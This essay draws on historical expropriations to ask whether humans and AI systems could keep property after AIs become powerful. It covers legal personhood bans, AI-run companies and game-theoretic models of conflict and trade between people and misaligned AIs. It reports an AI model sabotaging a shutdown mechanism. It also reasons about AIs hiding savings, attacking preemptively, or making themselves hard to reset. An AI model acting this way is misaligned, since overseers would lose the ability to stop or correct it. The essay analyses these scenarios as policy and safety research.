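In a well-run democracy, all five explanations usually apply at once. The government wants next year's taxes, a seizure would frighten other owners, courts would object, officials might refuse to carry it out, and most voters own something. Owners there are safe, but nobody can tell which of these conditions protects them. It is easier to tell in cases where some of the conditions were missing.

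The Cherokee and the Tasmanians lost their land to a foreign people, so their cases don't count for or against the claim about stable states. The cases are still useful for testing the explanations, because a good reason not to take property should hold for anyone with the power to take it.

### Cherokee farms

By 1830 the Cherokee had done most of what American presidents had asked of them. They had farms, a newspaper, and a constitution modelled on the American one. White supporters of removal claimed the Cherokee had made little progress. Wishart (1995), in *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal*, checked this claim against the statistical record and found that most households grew more food than they needed.

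Olson's ruler leaves productive people alone because their output would stop if he robbed them. But the Cherokee's surplus came from cleared land, which white farmers and slaves could work once the Cherokee were gone. Being productive made the Cherokee a better target because removal could, as Wishart points out, pass the gains from that land to its new white owners.

The Native Americans facing removal had no votes in Congress, but they had sympathisers there. Northern towns and churches petitioned against removal, and the Indian Removal Act passed the House in May 1830 by 102 votes to 97, after the Speaker had broken three ties on procedural votes. *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act* (Jenkins and Gray, 2023) found that members from districts where President Jackson was unpopular lost votes at the next election if they had backed removal.

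The Act only allowed the president to negotiate, and the Cherokee could legally refuse. In December 1835 a federal commissioner signed a treaty with a faction that was willing to leave, at a meeting that the principal chief's supporters boycotted. Between 300 and 500 Cherokee attended. The government later deported about 15,000, according to Saunt's *Unworthy Republic*, so at most one in thirty was there. The Senate ratified the treaty by 31 votes to 15, and one more vote against it would have denied it the required two-thirds.

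The US House of Representatives later recorded the gross price as $5.6 million, from which the government could deduct debts, claims and the cost of the removal. For nearly 7.9 million acres, that comes to about 71 cents an acre before deductions, when the government's minimum price for its own land was $1.25. Some of the Cherokee land was too mountainous to fetch that much, but some had gold. Gregg and Wishart (2012), in *The price of Cherokee removal*, estimate that unpaid land value was the largest Cherokee loss, followed by lost farm output. They put the deaths well below the usual figure of 4,000. Even so, relative to a year's income, removal cost the Cherokee more than any major war has cost Americans.

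Assadi argues that removal was a mistake even on selfish grounds. Thomas Jefferson had planned to teach Native nations modern farming, so that they would need much less land and the United States could take the rest. Assadi thinks this was working, and that breaking the deals made nations further west harder to negotiate with and later wars more costly. Gregg and Wishart find that American taxpayers bore about 44% of the total social cost, which gives his argument some support.

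But the people who gained from removal paid little of that cost. They included planters, land speculators, and investors in the north-eastern states and abroad, whom Lee and Saunt discuss in an interview. A seizure can benefit those who push it through even when the country as a whole loses by it, much as Anderson and McChesney say of the wars that followed.

Demand for the land mattered too. Native communities in Michigan had no more votes or soldiers than the Cherokee, but settlers wanted their land less. Only 651 of roughly 8,000 people moved west. Most of the rest stayed, on reservations or on land they bought at public sales with money the government had paid them for land they ceded earlier.

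### Tasmania after 1803

When Britain founded a colony in Tasmania in 1803, between 3,000 and 7,000 Aboriginal people lived on the island. The settlers wanted its grassland for sheep and had convicts to do the work. The Tasmanians had no votes, no outside ally, and no title that a colonial court would recognise. They fought back, killing more than 200 colonists in the war of the 1820s and early 1830s, while colonists killed at least several hundred of them. The government then moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most died. Forty-seven were left when the government closed the settlement in 1847. People descended from the Tasmanians, many of them through women who lived with seal hunters, still live in Tasmania.

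Assadi calls this the most plausible case he knows of in which taking everything clearly benefited the takers. He attributes it to an enormous gap in technology, the lack of a shared legal system, and the absence of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The last reason is doubtful, because a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, spent years travelling among the bands and persuaded many of them to leave their land. In 1846 survivors on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, insisting that they had given up their country by agreement with the governor and were not prisoners. So the colony could make a deal, but it had little reason to keep one with people who could no longer fight.

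### Jewish property in Germany

Assadi expects owners to be safer when they already share a property system with the people who could rob them. German Jews had lived under the same property law as other Germans, with full civil rights, since 1871.

The Nazi government used that law to rob them. A tax on emigrants, which an earlier government had introduced in 1931 to keep capital in the country, took a quarter of what they owned. The rest went into blocked accounts, and by mid-1938 the state was keeping 90% of any money it let them change into foreign currency, so someone who started with 100 could leave with 7.5. Boycotts and official pressure had by then cut the number of Jewish businesses from about 100,000 in 1933 to about 40,000. After the pogrom of November 1938, the government fined the victims a billion Reichsmarks, collected as a levy that reached 25% of each person's declared wealth.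 In December it gave itself the power to force the remaining owners to sell. From November 1941, any Jew who moved abroad forfeited everything to the state, and the government counted deportation as moving abroad.

Nazi officials expected to gain far more than they did. According to Ritschl's *Fiscal destruction* (2019), they believed that Jews, who were 0.77% of the population, owned up to 20% of Germany's wealth. That belief seems to have influenced their decision in 1936 to stop subsidising Jewish emigration and use Jewish property to help pay for war preparations. Ritschl estimates that Jews' share of the wealth roughly matched their share of the population. Taking everything would have made other Germans up to 25% richer on average (20/80) if the officials had been right, but only about 0.8% richer on Ritschl's estimate. Germany also drove out or murdered people who were, on average,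 better trained than other Germans.

Ritschl concludes that the spoils were much too small to explain the Holocaust as an economic crime. This fits Assadi's view that irrational ideology, rather than calculation, lies behind most exterminations. Assadi thinks this makes the Holocaust a poor guide to AI, because the usual worry about AI is that it will rob people as a means to some unrelated goal. But many Germans profited from the ideology, and someone who bought a neighbour's shop for half its value gained whatever he thought about race. And the prospect of losing productive taxpayers can deter a government only if it cares about the loss and estimates it correctly.

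### Japanese Americans in California and Hawaii

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude anyone it chose from military areas. The army used the order to send about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry to inland camps. Most were from the West Coast, and two-thirds were American citizens.

The government seized little of their property outright. It gave families days or weeks to leave, and they sold farms, boats and shops for whatever buyers would pay, or stored their goods and later found them looted. The state forced these sales and let the buyers keep the gains, so the sales count as expropriation. In 1983 a congressional commission estimated uncompensated property losses at $41 million to $206 million in 1945 dollars, or roughly $340 to $1,700 for each person sent to the camps. It estimated lost income at another $108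 million to $164 million.

Japanese American farmers grew roughly a third of California's vegetables, but this didn't protect them, because their competitors could take over the fields. In 1942, a representative of the growers around Salinas admitted to a magazine that the growers wanted the Japanese gone for selfish reasons.

In Hawaii, the same government interned far fewer people during the same war. About 158,000 people of Japanese ancestry lived there, more than a third of the population, and the army interned fewer than 2,000 of them, even though Japan had just bombed Hawaii. Their work did protect them, because nobody else was available to do it. Removing the rest would have taken away much of the workforce on the docks, building sites and plantations, and the local commander resisted pressure from Washington to try it.

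Voting power mattered too. The United States was also at war with Germany and Italy, and it interned several thousand German and Italian citizens individually, but it never removed everyone of German or Italian descent. German and Italian Americans had millions of votes. American law barred Japanese immigrants from becoming citizens, and many of their American-born children were too young to vote.

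The courts acted too late to save the property. In December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion order in *Korematsu v. United States*, and on the same day it ruled in another case that the government could not keep detaining citizens it accepted were loyal. By then many owners had lost their farms and shops. Under a 1948 law, the government paid about $37 million in compensation, and in 1988 Congress voted $20,000 for each survivor. American democracy did not prevent the loss, but it eventually repaid part of it, which the Cherokee's treaty money never came close to doing.

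### India's princes

Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. Assadi's example is the royal house of Hyderabad, which lost its state only in 1948, after the British had left. He uses this to show that a much stronger power can leave a weaker one's property alone.

The princes were useful to the British, though. They had soldiers, and they collected taxes and kept order in 560 or so states covering about two-fifths of India, which saved Britain the expense. From 1848 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and in 1856 he took the large kingdom of Awadh. The following year some of the dispossessed rulers and landowners joined a rebellion that nearly ended British power in northern India, while most of the big princes stayed loyal. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and the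 annexations almost stopped. This is probably the best historical example of people being protected by the fear of being next, because taking a few thrones had alarmed people who could fight, and Britain needed the remaining princes on its side.

After independence, the new Indian government absorbed the princes' states, sending the army into Hyderabad, and the princes no longer governed anyone. In return, the constitution guaranteed them tax-free annual payments. In 1970 the government tried to end these payments, but the Supreme Court stopped it. The next year, after Indira Gandhi had won a landslide election, Parliament amended the constitution to end them. Many of the families still had palaces and private fortunes, but the constitution had protected their payments for only about twenty years once most voters no longer needed the princes.

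### Whether people could live among AIs as retirees

People often use retirees, who keep their assets without working, as a model for human owners in a world where AI systems hold the power.

The economist Robin Hanson made the comparison early, in *Prefer law to values* (2009). When he asked his students what kind of robots they would like to see, most wanted weak, short-lived, low-status ones. Experts at a workshop were happy for robots to be powerful as long as they had the right values. Hanson thinks both groups missed the point. If you had to move to another country, you would look for one where your skills were in demand, good things were cheap, and theft and violence were kept in check. You wouldn't look for one whose people were stupid and sickly, or choose it by their answers to a survey of values. If you were retiring there, your skills would matter less and the law would matter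 more.

Hanson argues that once robots are far more capable than people, everyone will be in the retiree's position. If robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people's savings should buy them a comfortable life in a very rich world, whatever the robots want for themselves.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who co-wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compares AIs with workers whose taxes support old people. An American on a six-figure salary pays roughly a fifth of it in taxes that go to the old. Few would voluntarily give that much to a retired millionaire. Workers pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse, though they might leave if the tax were 99% or if the law forbade them to work. Patel thinks AIs could accept human law and taxes for similar reasons. An AI firm that left to build its own economy in a desert would fall behind rivals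 that stayed and leased people's factories and power supplies.

Patel's taxpayers find it easier to pay than not to because a tax office and a police force enforce payment. If AIs ran both, they could stop collecting taxes. AIs also gain less from staying in the existing system as they build their own factories and power stations.

His example also covers payments to the old, which are much less secure than their savings. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into Social Security for nineteen years. In 1956 the United States deported him because he had once been a Communist, and stopped his pension. The Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension in 1960, ruling that he had no property right to the benefits. Britain raises state pensions every year for people who live there, but not for about 450,000 who have moved to countries such as Canada and Australia. Someone who began drawing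 the full basic pension in Canada in 2000 still gets £67.50 a week, while someone with the same record in Britain gets about £185. Until 2024, those emigrants also lost the vote after fifteen years abroad. But they kept their houses and bank accounts, which supports Hanson's comparison.

Retirees who stay at home can vote, and about three-quarters of Americans over 65 do so in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25. They also have children, who would have to support them if they lost their savings and who expect to inherit whatever is left. Family ties protected a few people even in Nazi Germany, where most of the Jews who were still living openly in 1945 had a non-Jewish husband or wife. People living among AIs might have neither votes that counted nor relatives in power.

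Workers also expect to grow old, but this doesn't give selfish young workers enough reason to leave retirees' savings alone. Suppose there are three workers for every retiree, and the workers take savings of 100 from each retiree, so that each worker gets 33. Suppose too that if they do this, the next generation is certain to take 100 from each of them at 65. At a discount rate of 4%, that future loss is equivalent to losing 82 today for a 60-year-old, 38 for a 40-year-old and 25 for a 30-year-old. A selfish worker younger than about 37 would vote for the seizure even knowing he would later lose his own savings. Retirees are safe partly because they and older workers outvote selfish young workers.

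An AI that expected a better model to replace it in two years would have a stronger motive than most human workers to protect the property of the retired, since at a 4% discount rate, a loss of 100 in two years is equivalent to a loss of about 92 today. But it would need to have savings by then and to care about keeping them. On AXRP, Assadi suggested that some AIs might want to retire, like founders who work hard for ten years to spend the rest of their lives on a yacht. Daniel Filan answered that people retire because they age, and that anyone building an AI to work would prefer one that didn't want to retire. Assadi agreed, and said he didn't want to rely much on the example of human retirees, because people have special norms about the old.

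Retirees who move abroad are a better test and closer to what Hanson described. A British couple in Spain can't vote in national elections and may have no family there, and few Spanish workers expect to become British pensioners. The couple still keeps its villa, but Spain has other reasons to leave it alone. It wants their spending, its courts apply the same property law to Spaniards, and seizing villas would damage relations with Britain and deter other foreign buyers. Human owners could count on similar protection only if AIs wanted their money or had to worry about other governments.

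### What separates the losses from the survivals

The table sets the groups against the five explanations, with Hawaii on its own row.

| Group | Did the takers need its work or help? | Did other powerful owners fear being next? | Did courts or officials protect it? | Could it make a seizure costly by force? | Did it have voters on its side? | What happened to its property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
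| Cherokee, 1830s | No | No | A court did, but the president ignored it | Barely | Almost half the House, but no votes of its own | Lost nearly all its eastern land |
| Tasmanians, from 1803 | No | No | No | For a few years | No | Lost the whole island |
| German Jews, 1933–1945 | Useful, but the state didn't care | No | No | No | No | Lost nearly everything |
| Japanese Americans, West Coast, 1942 | Useful, but replaceable | No | Too late | No | Few | Lost much of it, with some later repayment |
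| Japanese Americans, Hawaii, 1942 | Yes | No | The local commander did | No | Some | Mostly kept it |
| Indian princes, 1858–1947 | Yes | Yes | Britain kept its promise | Yes, if they acted together | Voters didn't decide | Mostly kept it |
| Retirees in rich democracies | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Keep nearly all of it |

Every group that lost its property was easy to pick out, had little or no say in the government that took it, and couldn't fight back for long. Being easy to pick out isn't enough to cause a loss, since princes and pensioners can be easy to pick out and still keep their property. It matters because people outside the group can feel safe when its property is taken, so the fear of setting a precedent protects the group less, as Niemöller's story showed.

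Three of the four groups that lost their property were productive by the takers' own standards. Work protected owners only where the takers needed it and couldn't get it from anyone else, as in Hawaii. People would lose that protection in a world where AIs can do every job. Retirees are the only group in the table that kept their property without useful work or the means to fight. They provide most of the evidence that idle human owners would be safe, but their votes may have protected them.

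### How much a few chosen cases can support

Historians remember these losses because they were terrible, and they rarely write about weak minorities that kept their property. The cases can therefore show what kind of group loses its property, but not how often. If four out of 200 groups with no votes and no means of resistance lost everything, the risk for such a group was 2%. If it was four out of eight, the risk was 50%, but the table would look the same. The United States has about 13 million permanent residents who aren't citizens. They can't vote in federal elections and the government has a list of them, yet they mostly keep their homes.

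Individual decisions could also have gone the other way. The Removal Act would have failed in the House if three of its supporters had voted against it. Saunt suggests that a delay might have let the southern nations keep their homelands until the Civil War. Jenkins and Gray reply that this would have required a series of unlikely events.

Other patterns fit the table just as well. In every loss, the takers regarded the owners as racially inferior or alien, and the 1983 commission blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership" for the camps. If prejudice caused these losses, we can learn little about AIs from them, unless AIs acquire something like prejudice. But while prejudice determined who lost property, many people, such as the growers of Salinas and the buyers of Jewish shops, took part for the money, which suggests that prejudice wasn't the only cause.

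### Conquerors who took less than everything

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and others who worry about AI often point to technologically advanced societies that killed weaker ones and took what they had. Assadi replies that such cases are unusual. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. The Romans didn't take most of Gaul from the Gauls. When the Mongols conquered northern China, some of them wanted to turn it into pasture, but an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

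Assadi is probably right that few conquerors have taken everything, but owners can still lose most of what they have. He calls Jefferson's plan economically rational though not just. It would have left Native nations with perhaps a tenth of their land, after sales that Assadi describes as semi-coerced. Filan objected on AXRP that conquerors have often enslaved people or taken part of their property, and Assadi accepted that some of this was rational.

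Assadi's examples are also a weaker guide to AI because the conquerors needed the people they had conquered, as Olson's theory would predict. The Mongols spared Chinese farmers so they could tax them, and Spain gave titles to Aztec royals because, as Assadi says, this made Mexico easier to run. Britain kept the princes for the same reason. None of these conquerors spared the property of people who could do nothing for them. Assadi's proposal is meant for a time when people can do nothing for AIs, so it has to rely on the AIs' fear for their own property. In these examples, such fear protected only the princes, who had armies.

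## Whether people and states would respect property owned by AI systems

AIs must own property before they can fear losing it, and at the end of 2026 no American court would recognise anything as theirs. US law treats an AI system as something that people or companies own or provide, so it can't hold title, make a binding contract or sue. No other country appears to have gone further. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for some robots, but the EU never created one. Like the Alaskans, AIs are the possible owners here, and people have the power to take anything AIs came to own.

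### State bans and ways round them

In 2022 Idaho passed a law under which AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment "shall not be granted personhood". Its sponsor had warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). A 2024 Utah law forbids any government body to recognise personhood in AI, weather, plants or astronomical objects (Counsel Stack, *Utah § 63G-32-102*). According to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, the bill defines personhood to include the rights of "a person other than an individual", so Utah denies AIs even the kind of personhood that companies have.

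Idaho and Utah clearly have such bans, but sources disagree about whether other states do. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four states, adding North Dakota and Tennessee. But Liebman found that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's bill excluded AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). That wording alone might still allow AI to have a legal status like a company's.

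More states may follow. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The bill apparently went no further, since *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (HPPR, 2026) describes a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI rules. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator announced a similar bill in September. The bans change little for now because AIs already had no rights. AI Frontiers points out that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own.

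An AI can still manage property that legally belongs to someone else, and the existing bans don't address whether an AI may run a company. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but they could leave most decisions to an AI and supervise it. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company whose founding agreement requires it to do whatever a program decides, and then resign as its last member. Many states dissolve a company that goes without members for long, so the arrangement might not last. A trust for an AI has a different problem, because someone must be able to sue a trustee who misuses the money, and an AI can't. Many states allow trusts for pets by letting a person enforce them on the animal's behalf, and a lawyer could try the same for an AI.

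If people own the company, its funds have the same protection against the state as any other human property, but the AI has no protection against the owners, who can dismiss it and keep the money.

### Deciding which AI is the owner

If the law did let AIs own property, it would have to define what counts as one AI. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks an AI to speed up their home internet. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap models to test nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some part of this swarm has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody can say which AI approved the connection.

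Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish "thin" identity, which links each action to a responsible person, from "thick" identity. Thick identity means picking out a lasting AI agent with its own fairly consistent goals, so that a fine penalizes the agent that broke the law. Ownership also requires thick identity. If an AI with $1 million copies itself, the law must settle whether the original keeps the money or the copies share it. It must also settle who owns the money after a company has replaced the AI's weights, instructions and memory one by one.

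We may not be able to settle this from the AIs' own behaviour. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. This suggests that some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own, while others may not.

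The article's solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and only actions signed with that key would count as the company's. The AI in charge could issue limited permissions, such as letting a copy spend up to $100. AIs need computing power and money for almost any goal, so the AIs in charge would have a reason to keep out AIs with different goals. A-corps that failed to would tend to lose their money and close. Over time, the surviving companies would behave like single agents, and courts could fine them without first settling what an AI is.

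This would make AI property easier to identify, but the human shareholders would still own the company. The arrangement might also be easy to abuse. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises an argument by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank that owners could split a business into many AI entities, each with too little money to pay for the harm it did. Many entities would also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. *How to Count AIs* predicts that registration and funding costs would discourage splitting, but this would work only if the law made those costs high enough.

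Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, would instead assign every AI to a human or a firm. If an AI can be traced to its creator, the creator should own it and what it makes, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. This would preserve the reward for building AIs and keep someone responsible for them. An AI that can't be traced should go to the server's owner if it runs on a private server, or to the first person who gains access and takes control if it runs in a large cloud service.

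Fagan worries mainly about tax. Suppose a tax-filing service makes $10 profit on each return and pays 21% of that in corporation tax. An ownerless AI with the same costs and no tax bill could charge $2.10 less and keep the same amount. People might then give up ownership of their AIs. Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty for capturing ownerless AIs when capture wouldn't otherwise be profitable.

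That would solve the tax problem, but it would also reward people for seizing whatever an independent AI had earned. Taxing the AI directly would also solve the problem, if the law let the AI hold a bank account and owe taxes.

### Trade between people and AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* uses a game between people and misaligned AIs to argue for giving AIs property. The AIs have some chance of winning a conflict but are not certain to win. People attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or otherwise stopping them from pursuing their goals, and the AIs attack by permanently disempowering people. The table gives the payoffs.

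| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein think current law creates it because companies own their AIs and want to replace any whose goals differ from the company's, and governments would help them do so. Threatening to punish an AI does little to deter it if it already expects its company to shut it down.

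A right not to be deleted might help, but only under some payoffs. People could still make the AIs work for them, and Salib and Goldstein suppose that this gives people 3,500 and the AIs 1,500. The AIs then do better to obey than to fight, and people do better to exploit them than to leave them alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that amount works, because the AIs need more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them. The AIs would also doubt that people would keep a promise that cost them money.

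Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. It also needs property rights, or someone could take the computing time as soon as the AI received it, and the right to sue people who damage it, or they could threaten it into accepting their offers. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Courts could not enforce a contract not to fight, because the winner of a fight could destroy them, but they can enforce a long series of small deals.

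The total of 5,000 leaves out discounting, which limits how much even endless trade can be worth. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but with a discount factor of δ between trades, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. That allows a discount rate of up to about 24% a year with one trade a day, but only 0.06% with one trade a year. The payoffs are only illustrative, and AIs might make millions of deals a day, but the result depends on trade being large compared with the gain from an attack.

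Attacking also remains the best response to an attack. Let *V* be the value of lasting trade to an AI, and *p* the chance it gives that people will trade rather than attack. Trading is worth *pV* to it, and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), so it trades if

*p* ≥ 1,000/(*V* − 4,000)

If *V* is 10,000, the AI needs to think there is at least a one in six chance that people will trade. If *V* is 5,100, it needs to be 91% sure. This is a good reason to give AIs rights before they are dangerous, as Salib and Goldstein recommend, because people could then show that they keep their bargains while they are still free to break them.

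The authors admit that rights do not restrain an AI that could win easily or that no longer gains from trade. People are safer if the AI is short of chips than if it is short of energy, which people also need. An AI that is harmless when it receives rights could use its earnings to become strong enough to win.

### Wages as a reward for alignment

Assadi separately argues for letting AIs keep their wages because companies would then profit more from aligning them. Suppose an AI does work worth 100 a year. If the company keeps everything but spends 10 on making a misaligned AI behave, it gets 90 from the misaligned AI and 100 from an aligned one. If AIs could demand wages, the misaligned one might hold out for 50 to spend on its own goals, while the aligned one would want the company to have the money. Alignment would then be worth at least 50 a year to the company instead of 10.

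This would give companies a stronger financial reason to work on a problem that they might otherwise contain with monitoring. But the law would reward them for AIs that hand over their wages, and those AIs may not be safe. A company could train an AI to ask for no pay without changing its other goals. Even an AI that truly wanted its company to prosper might harm everyone else to make that happen.

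### When confiscation would start to pay

Suppose AIs own assets worth 100, and trade with the AIs brings people 6 a year. At a discount rate of 4%, that trade is worth 6/0.04 = 150. If seizing the assets would end the trade, people would gain 100 and lose 150, so they would be better off not seizing them. But if the AIs' assets grew to 200 while the trade still brought people 6 a year, seizing them would leave people 50 better off.

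At 4% a year, seizure becomes profitable once AIs own more than 25 times what people gain from them each year. AIs' assets never reach that multiple if trade grows as fast as they do, but eventually will if AIs save most of their income and people have less and less to sell them.

In the model in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an attack is worth 5,000 in every round however much the AIs have earned, so the model doesn't show how their savings would affect people's incentive to attack. Suppose the AIs save the 3 they earn from each trade and people can seize those savings too. With one trade a day and a discount rate of 4% a year, continued trade is worth about 27,900 to people. After about 7,600 trades, or 21 years, people would gain more by taking the savings plus the original 5,000. An AI that could calculate this in advance would have reason to hide its savings or attack before then.

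One of the article's several partial answers is that conflict destroys part of what the sides are fighting over. In one example it destroys 20%, which would reduce the 200 in the earlier calculation to 160 and still leave seizure slightly worthwhile. Seizure would not be worthwhile if conflict destroyed more than a quarter, but taking money from a bank account destroys almost nothing.

Salib and Goldstein also consider whether a government might tax AIs so heavily that their property became worthless to them. They reply that few governments do this to foreign companies or non-citizens, who mostly can't vote either, because it would destroy the gains from dealing with them. But governments have often seized foreign companies' property, which makes those companies a doubtful example. Foreign companies can also go home and ask their own government for help, whereas no government yet represents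 AIs.

AIs could make themselves safer from seizure by saving less. The article imagines an AI that only wants to find prime numbers. If this AI spent each payment on computing as soon as it arrived, there would be little to seize. But the AI would then lack the fear for its own property that Assadi relies on.

### How well the five explanations protect AI owners

Farmers plant less after being robbed, but a company could restart a robbed AI from a copy saved before the seizure, or retrain it to work for nothing, so output might hardly fall. Japanese Americans in Hawaii kept their property largely because nobody else could do their work, but copies of an AI could replace it. The desire for future output would therefore give people a reason to respect AIs' property only if they can't easily reset the AIs, or if AIs do better work when they expect to keep what they earn.

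Taking property from AIs would frighten few other owners, since human owners know they are not AIs. Companies might worry because they too are legal persons without being human. But Liebman points out that laws in Idaho and Utah deny personhood to AI without removing it from companies, and this kind of distinction lets other owners feel safe.

People who had lent money to AIs would be more worried about the state confiscating the AIs' property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* gives the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants couldn't recover loans to people in its prisons, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. If AIs borrowed from many people, or sold them shares in their businesses, some voters would have a reason to defend the AIs' property.

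Courts would probably offer little protection at first. Even if a legislature gave AIs property rights, a later one could repeal them, and the courts might then rule that AIs had never really owned anything, as the US Supreme Court did with the Tee-Hit-Tons. Human officials would have to refuse orders to take AIs' property, and few would risk their jobs for machines until AIs had owned property long enough for it to seem normal.

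AIs are also in a weak position to defend their property by force. They run on other people's computers and use other people's electricity, so whoever controls a data centre can switch an AI off before taking its money. *Against Coercion* proposes giving AIs ownership of their own computers, but this would remove only part of the weakness, because somebody else could still cut the power.

Copying makes AIs harder to rob. An AI with copies in ten countries can survive a raid in one of them, and it can move a digital currency abroad in minutes if it has the password. Countries might then compete for AIs' work by promising to protect their earnings. But governments can still seize digital wealth. In 2021 American investigators obtained the key to an account holding most of the ransom that a pipeline company had paid to hackers, and took back 63.7 bitcoins. Governments can also forbid banks and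 cloud companies to deal with an AI, which would leave it unable to spend its money.

Voters are the weakest protection. Tennessee's legislators passed their bill by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. Giving AIs votes would be dangerous because, as AI Frontiers warns, a company could create huge numbers of digital voters by copying. Without votes, AIs would have to rely on people who gained from trading with them, and those people might be a minority. In the earlier example, if a majority of voters received a third of the 150 that trade was worth, they would lose 50 by ending it. If the seized 100 were shared equally among all voters, that majority would receive more than 50, so they would gain from the seizure even though people as a whole would be poorer.

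AI owners would therefore be less secure than almost any group of human owners in a stable democracy. Their best protection would be to make themselves hard to reset, easy to move and useful to many voters, but the first two would also make them harder to control.

### Whether rights would speed up a loss of control

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that personhood for today's leading AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". Hoel and Aguirre doubt that these systems are conscious, and think that even a conscious swarm would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. They also object to company-like status and recommend control by natural persons, among other measures. An AI with a bank account could rent computers, hire people and pay for lobbying without having to steal or deceive anyone. AI Frontiers acknowledges this risk, but adds that a sufficiently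 powerful AI might gather wealth without legal status anyway.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AIs' rights. AIs could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight. They would have to disclose how they used their computing power. Fines would depend on how much power a violation could bring the AI, because the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. Ownership makes these duties easier to enforce, since an AI with money has something to lose.

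They conclude that rights are more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one. But this depends on their assumption that without rights, conflict with AIs of moderate power is "practically assured". If the chance of a disastrous conflict without rights were only 20%, rights would be worth granting only if they carried a risk below 20%, including the risk that AIs use their earnings to become unbeatable. Nobody has a good estimate of the risk with or without rights.

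Other critics, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, fear that rights would stop people from switching off a dangerous AI. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American law could allow a mandatory off-switch even if an AI had a right to go on existing. The switch would suspend the AI and store its weights and current state, so that people could restart it after a later review. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. A court could treat property the same way, freezing a suspended AI's assets until the review. That would let people act quickly without giving them a financial reason to switch off rich AIs.

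### What freeing AIs would take from their present owners

Companies own the AIs they build, and many have spent heavily on them. A law that let these AIs leave, or keep their wages, would take something valuable from the companies. Unless the companies were fully compensated, this would be expropriation, even if the law's purpose was to make property rights more secure.

When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire, the Act of 1833 set aside £20 million for slaveholders. This was about 40% of the government's yearly spending, but less than half of what officials thought the slaves were worth on the market. The people who had been enslaved received nothing, and most had to keep working for the same owners without wages for part of the week until 1838, so they bore some of the cost of compensating the owners. The comparison concerns only how a state pays owners for a kind of property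 it abolishes, and doesn't depend on AIs being like enslaved people.

Slaveholders had many allies in Parliament, which helps explain why taxpayers compensated them. AI companies would probably have enough influence to demand the same. Paying the companies in full could be very expensive, and if AIs had to buy their own freedom out of their wages, they would have less to lose in the meantime. It would be cheaper to apply the law only to AIs that companies start building after it passes. Companies would still lose profits they had hoped for, but they would know the rule before they spent the money.

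## How owners can lose out without having anything seized

A law that freed AI systems would take property from particular companies on a particular day. Owners can also lose out slowly, even while the courts uphold their titles.

Taxes and inflation can together shrink an owner's wealth. In 1975 a British saver in the highest tax bracket paid 98% tax on investment income. On government bonds paying 14%, the saver earned 0.28% after tax, while prices rose 24%. Even if the bonds held their price, the savings lost about 19% of their purchasing power in a year. A tax can also exceed everything an asset earns. Trammell and Patel point out that if an acre rents for $100 a year and the yearly tax on it is $120, nobody will want to own it.

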